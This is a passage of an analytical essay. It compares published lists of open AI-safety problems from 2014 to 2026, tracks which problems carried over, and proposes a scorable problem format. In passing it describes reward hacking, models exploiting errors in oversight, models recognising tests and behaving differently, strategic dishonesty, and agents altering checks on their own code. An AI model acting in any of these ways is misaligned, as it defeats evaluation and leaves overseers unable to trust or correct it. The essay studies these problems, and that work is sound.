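- *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sets out 12 problems in machine learning (ML). Two of its four authors had also worked on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".
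- *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) is about working out which computations take place inside a neural network.
- *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) has 18 challenges, which its authors break down into more than 200 research questions.
- Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) is an unnumbered collection in six groups.
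- *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has 29 authors and three groups of problems.
- *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) came out of a conference of more than 100 people and has 13 sections.
- The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (2025) covers six areas of risk, such as cyberattacks and autonomous systems. The institute also runs a fund, the Alignment Project, with its own longer set of questions.
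- *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) updates the 2025 version. It again has 13 sections, plus a companion report on AI agents.

When several of these lists include the same problem, that is weaker evidence of its importance than it looks, because some lists draw on others. The 2025 Singapore Consensus, for example, drew on the lists by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Anwar's team.

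### Where the old problems went

The lists from 2014 to 2018 have 38 entries in total, and merging those that overlap leaves 17 problems. The table shows which of the 17 appear in each of four later lists that cover alignment broadly. It omits the two interpretability lists, because none of the 17 is mainly about interpretability, and the UK institute's questions, because they focus heavily on one old problem, scalable oversight. It also omits the 2025 Singapore Consensus, which the 2026 edition replaced.

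A problem counts as present only if a heading names it or clearly covers it. "Successor?" marks a different question on the same topic, which might or might not be a real successor.

| Problem, 2014–2018 | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Anwar and colleagues, 2024 | Anthropic, 2025 | Singapore Consensus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Renamed: unintended consequences | Renamed: underspecified goals | Absent | Renamed: unintended consequences |
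| Reward hacking | Renamed: proxy gaming | Renamed: undesirable behaviours | Renamed: exploitable errors in oversight | Carried over |
| Scalable oversight | Absent | Carried over | Split into four | Carried over |
| Safe exploration | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Distributional shift | Split into four | Split | Split | Split |
| Accepting correction and shutdown | Absent | Absent | Absent | Renamed: interruptibility |
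| Incentives to deceive or seek power | Absent | Renamed: undesirable behaviours | Successor? AI control | Successor? Loss of control |
| Learning what people value | Carried over | Successor? Which values a model holds | Absent | Renamed: specification |
| Uncertainty about what is right | Renamed: value clarification | Renamed: conflicts between values | Absent | Renamed: pluralistic alignment |
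| Unwanted sub-agents | Absent | Renamed: mesa-optimization | Absent | Absent |
| Ontology identification | Absent | Renamed: concept mismatch | Absent | Absent |
| Imitating people safely | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Avoiding extreme or borderline solutions | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Naturalised induction | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Decision theory | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
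| Logical uncertainty | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Trusting successors | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The rule about headings is strict. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues warn under "translating values into action" that parts of a system may pursue their own goals. This is the problem of unwanted sub-agents, but the heading doesn't mention it. A more generous scorer would find fewer gaps, though probably not among the mathematical problems near the bottom of the table.

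Ten of the 17 old problems appear in at least one of the four newer lists, but only reward hacking and distributional shift appear in all four. If each pairing of an old problem with a newer list is counted as one cell, the old problem survives in 26 cells, and in 14 of those only its name has changed. Only three cells contain a question that may be a successor to the old problem.

Two of those three don't hold up. In 2016 Taylor and colleagues asked how to build a system that has no incentive to deceive people or compete with them for resources. Anthropic's question about AI control is how to deploy a system so that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. People ask this because nobody has answered the older question. The 2026 Singapore Consensus includes work on loss of control for the same reason, and that work is largely about measuring how far AI systems can and do undermine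 oversight. In mathematics, a successor question usually starts from an answer to the earlier one, whereas these researchers are looking for a way to manage without an answer.

### Questions the older lists did not ask

Most of the new topics exist because the systems are new. Anwar and colleagues justify their list partly by noting that language models raise problems earlier lists do not discuss. Some are about security, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and poisoned training data. Others are about understanding the models, such as whether the reasoning a model writes down is the reasoning that led to its answer.

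Interpretability has grown the most, from no entry of its own on the older lists to two lists devoted entirely to it. Researchers once hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely, but *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) describes a "pragmatic" approach that uses simple tools on specific safety problems, such as detecting a hidden goal. The 2026 Singapore Consensus reports that some developers use interpretability in their safety evaluations, but that it is unclear how much interpretability adds to simpler methods.

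Another new problem is that models can recognise tests. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues had only analogies for this: simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" whenever a monitor was watching, and Volkswagen cars designed to get past emissions checks. By 2026 it was a practical obstacle. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that Claude 4.6's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo's evaluations could not provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment.

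Open-weight models pose a different problem, because anyone can download them and train the safeguards away. Filtering dangerous biology out of a model's training data made the model more than ten times as resistant to relearning it as methods applied after training did. The best methods for making a finished model forget something withstand only a few hundred steps of retraining.

AI companies now also use models to develop and oversee other models. The 2026 Consensus calls it a core gap that nobody has verified the alignment of the overseeing models. MIRI's researchers had a similar worry in 2014, when they asked how an agent could prove that a successor was trustworthy. The topic has now returned without the mathematics, as the practical question of what people can check about the overseeing models.

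The newest lists also cover topics well outside alignment. The 2026 Consensus has a separate part on helping society withstand accidents and misuse. Anthropic's *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute* (2026) sets out four research areas, including AI's effects on the economy and AI systems that do AI research.

Eight of the 12 problems on the 2021 list continue older ones, four of them as parts of distributional shift. The other four are hidden functions in models, turning values into action, machine learning for cybersecurity, and better decision-making by institutions. The turnover share is 33% after about five years. Differences in taste between compilers probably explain less of this turnover than they did for the Clay problems, since two people worked on both the 2016 and 2021 lists.

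Comparing only the headings of the two Singapore lists understates how much changed between them. At most two of the 13 headings from 2026 have no counterpart in 2025, a turnover share of 15% or less. But the text under the old headings has changed a good deal, partly because the problem of models recognising when they are being tested became much more urgent within the year.

### Scalable oversight under a new name

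Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate "proxy gaming" with the same boat race that OpenAI had used as an example of reward hacking, so the two terms name the same problem. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues described scalable oversight as the problem of how an agent can learn to do what people want when they can check only a few of its actions. Anthropic splits scalable oversight into four parts, one of which is how to improve oversight "despite systematic, exploitable errors in the oversight signal".

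Anthropic compares the situation to a clever student whose tests are written by a less intelligent teacher. The student may learn to give whatever answers earn high marks, even ones the student knows are wrong. R is the reward the model receives, and R* is the reward it should receive. If people judge a false answer correct, R is high and R* is low. A model that can predict R − R* can earn more by exploiting people's mistakes than by answering correctly.

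To be a real successor, the 2025 question has to meet the four conditions from the discussion of philosophy:

1. **Do specialists accept an answer to the old question?** Only in part. Reinforcement learning from human feedback answers the narrow question of how to train a useful agent with little feedback, but not the broader one about work that people can't check.
2. **Could someone know the old answer without knowing the new one?** Yes. The method can succeed where people judge reliably, as with the simulated robot's backflip, and that says little about tasks where they make consistent mistakes.
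3. **Does the new question arise from the old answer?** Largely. Once models were training on predicted human judgements, errors in those judgements became something a model could learn to exploit. But Taylor and colleagues had already asked in 2016 how an overseer could judge a system's work, so the worry is older than the method.
4. **Does the old answer rule anything out?** It rules out the idea that a shortage of feedback is the main obstacle. It does not settle whether people can supervise systems that are more capable than they are.

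The question passes, with reservations about three of the four conditions. It is a better successor than Jackson's question about sensations was to Descartes's question about mind and matter, because the answer to its predecessor removed one obstacle and exposed another. It is a weaker successor than Langlands's conjecture, which contains Artin's law as a special case.

Researchers have since made the question more precise. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team has considered a procedure in which AI systems debate and people are sometimes consulted. The team assumes that people get a small, unidentified share of the questions wrong. If those errors could change the final answer, the procedure should detect this and flag the answer as uncertain.

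Suppose a debate consults people on 100 claims and ε is 2%. If the final answer is "safe" only when all 100 claims are true, two mistakes are enough to change it, so the debate should report that it is uncertain. If the answer depends on a majority, and people accept 70 of the claims, no two mistakes can change it. The team admits that this still requires a big assumption about people, though a weaker one than assuming that their errors are unbiased. A theorist can try to prove that a given form of debate has this property, which was not possible with the question as it was stated in 2016.

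### Too few solutions to judge by

At the historical pace for famous conjectures, people would solve only about 6% to 10% of a list in ten years. The 6% comes from a half-life of 117 years, and the 10% from a rate of 1% a year. The table applies both rates to five of the alignment lists as of 5 December 2026.

| List | Entries | Age in years | Expected solutions | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
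| MIRI, 2014 | 15 | 12 | 1.0–1.7 | 16–34% |
| "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", 2016 | 5 | 10.5 | 0.3–0.5 | 59–73% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | 12 | 5.2 | 0.4–0.6 | 54–69% |
| Nanda, 2022 | 200 | 3.9 | 5–8 | 1% or less |
| Anwar and colleagues, 2024 | 18 | 2.6 | 0.3–0.5 | 63–76% |

Finding no solutions would be unremarkable for every list except Nanda's. People who cite these lists as proof that alignment research has failed are expecting it to move much faster than mathematics did before 2026.

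Nanda's list is long enough to be informative after four years, but the available records don't show how many of its problems have been solved. A reader made the *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability* to help people find problems and avoid duplicating work. By July 2023, 12 of the 200 problems had "existing work", according to a prediction market, *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023). Despite its title, the market was to pay out according to the share of problems with existing work, not the share solved. Treating that share as a resolution rate would mean counting 6% of the list as solved in seven months, when researchers might only have started on those problems.

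The choice of pace also matters a lot. If alignment researchers had matched the 2026 rate in mathematics, about 60% a year, for six months, they would have solved about three of the 12 problems from 2021. Specialists don't accept a full solution to any of the 12.

### Why conjectures are a poor comparison

The systems that alignment researchers study keep changing, whereas the zeta function was the same in 2026 as in 1859. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues wanted AI systems that could find and repair flaws in software. The 2026 Singapore Consensus reports that new models have increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Researchers got the tool they wanted, but attackers can use similar tools, and the Consensus also reports a steep rise in the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. A score for this entry would have to show both that the tools had improved and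 that the threat had grown.

Many entries on the newer lists are areas of work rather than questions. "Cyber misuse" and "criminal misuse" in the UK institute's agenda, like Hilbert's 23rd problem, could never be finished. Anwar and colleagues do pose questions, but describe them as "fairly open-ended" and roughly the size of a graduate thesis. A student can write a good thesis on such a question without resolving it. Anthropic concedes that many of its questions about measuring alignment are "vague or ill-defined".

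People also write these lists for reasons other than recording what is unknown. Nanda told an audience that his talk, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, was "in part an ad" for his list. Anwar and colleagues wrote mainly for researchers new to the field. Sharkey and colleagues prepared their list for Schmidt Sciences, a funder. The UK institute's agenda includes its hiring priorities, and the institute's Alignment Project awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round. Hilbert also wanted to attract people to his problems, but he didn't fund work on them.

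These purposes affect which problems get onto a list. A good problem for recruiting is one that a newcomer can start on within weeks, and a good problem for a funder's list is one that more money would help with. Neither has to be among the most important problems in the field. Hendrycks and colleagues dealt with this fairly openly by rating each of their problems for importance, neglect and tractability. They gave unintended consequences, their name for side effects, the lowest rating for tractability. This meant that they didn't expect even a large research effort to be very fruitful yet, and research on penalties for side effects did fade.

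None of the broad alignment lists has a record of what became of its problems, like the one Bloom keeps for the Erdős problems. The 2026 Singapore Consensus comes closest, with a short note on recent developments under nearly every heading. According to one note, leading models now make fewer false statements by accident, although researchers have documented cases of strategic dishonesty. The notes are useful, but they don't show which of the 2025 priorities anyone has dealt with.

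### Three explanations for the pattern

Most of the old problems appear on the newer lists under new names, and few have led to new problems, so people disagree about what kind of field this is.

The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team treats alignment as a young field that is still working out which questions to ask. It plans to sketch an argument that each promising approach would make a system safe, then look for gaps. It expects that many of these gaps can become well-defined problems in established fields such as theoretical computer science. The work on human error in debates is a good example. This explanation also fits the slow path from Artin's law to Langlands's conjectures. But one example doesn't show that most of the vague questions will become precise, and the 14 renamed cells suggest that many have not.

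Others treat alignment as engineering, in which people manage problems without ever fully solving them. Airlines, for example, have never eliminated crashes, but flying has become very safe. *The Checklist* (Bowman, 2024) sets out the goals that Anthropic or a similar company must meet for the development of superhuman AI to go well. On this view, success means having good enough safeguards in time.

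The strongest evidence for this view comes from security. A 2025 competition produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI systems, so a strict scorer would give adversarial robustness a zero. Yet the 2026 Singapore Consensus also reports that developers have greatly increased the effort needed to break their safeguards. It adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which suggests that the main difficulty is often getting companies to use them.

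In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed the main alignment research plans of the time and concluded that most did not address what he considers the hardest part of the problem. He expects an AI system's abilities to carry over to new situations much better than its good behaviour does. He compares this to evolution, which shaped people to have children, but people then used their intelligence to invent contraception.

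The newer lists give Soares some support. The 2026 Consensus defines alignment in terms of behaviour, goals and values, but says that research in practice covers only behaviour, because scientists largely don't know what goals, if any, today's systems have. Only one of the four lists in the table has a heading about accepting correction or shutdown. The title of *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) goes further, and the paper calls for scrutiny of the field's assumptions and of what its resources could achieve elsewhere.

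Even so, "avoids" seems too strong. AI control researchers assume that a model may be trying to cause harm, and those who study tests that models can recognise take deception seriously. MIRI's own researchers worked on the central question for years without solving it, so others had a reason to try something else.

I think the engineering view fits the lists best, because it explains why the same problems keep returning and why researchers have added so much about monitoring, testing and limiting damage. But engineers manage a risk by measuring how often things fail. If a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, the measured failure rate is a poor guide to how it will behave in use. Airlines could also learn from each crash, but a serious loss of control over an AI system might not allow a second attempt. The UK institute's team warns that no known technical safeguard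 is reliable for systems beyond AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The engineering view is therefore reasonable for today's systems, but it does not resolve Soares's worry about future ones.

### A list that someone could score

Some recent entries are already close to scorable. The Alignment Project calls for a test of how well AI models judge research advice, along with evidence that scores on it are not correlated with general progress in AI. If every larger model passed the test more easily, its scores would be weak evidence about alignment.

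A scorer would still need to know how many models to include and how low the correlation must be. With only five models, even a correlation of 0.8 would not be significant at the usual 5% level, so a researcher could report "no significant correlation" and have shown almost nothing. With 30 models, any correlation above about 0.36 would be significant.

A scorable list needs four things. Its entries must be precise, its authors must fix the criteria for a solution in advance, a named person must maintain it, and there must be set dates for reviewing it. As an example, take the advice in the 2026 Singapore Consensus on models that recognise tests. It suggests reducing the cues that give a test away, making evaluations harder to game, and watching for suspicious behaviour. These are sensible aims, but nobody could say when researchers had achieved them. A scorable version might look like this:

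| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Can developers test coding agents in a way that the agents can't tell from real work, so that the results match how they behave in use? |
| First criterion | Each of the five most capable public models reads 2,000 records, half from tests and half from real work whose owners gave consent. None identifies more than 55% correctly. |
| Second criterion | The rate of one kind of misconduct, such as altering the checks on their own code, differs by no more than a quarter between the tests and real use. The maintainer chooses the misconduct before anyone runs the tests. |
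| Third criterion | A team with no connection to the first repeats both results. |
| Negative answer | The entry also counts as solved if nearly all specialists accept an argument that no such test can exist. |
| Maintainer | One named editor, who publishes the reasons for every decision, and two outside judges who have no stake in the result |
| Dates | Opened on 1 January 2027 and reviewed every 1 January, with that year's models |

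Guessing would give a score of 50%, and with 2,000 records chance rarely moves it by more than about two percentage points. A limit of 55% therefore leaves a little room for luck and for small clues that don't matter. The second criterion is necessary because a model might recognise a test and act as if it hadn't.

The annual review is needed because AI systems change. A method that worked in 2027 might fail on 2029 models, and the entry would then go back to "open", with both dates on record. A list of alignment problems would be misleading without such a rule, though mathematicians rarely need one.

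Fixed criteria also have drawbacks. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a governor of Delhi who offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. Researchers could similarly tune their tests to get below 55% without making them more realistic. Keeping the 2,000 records secret until the review would make this harder. Printing the original, vaguer question next to the precise one would also help, because a narrow answer may leave out what people most wanted to know.

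The main obstacle is probably that maintaining a list is dull and earns little credit. Volunteers did it for Nanda's problems, and Bloom does it for Erdős's. A funder could pay for it. One per cent of the Alignment Project's first-round awards is £270,000, which should be enough to employ a maintainer for several years.
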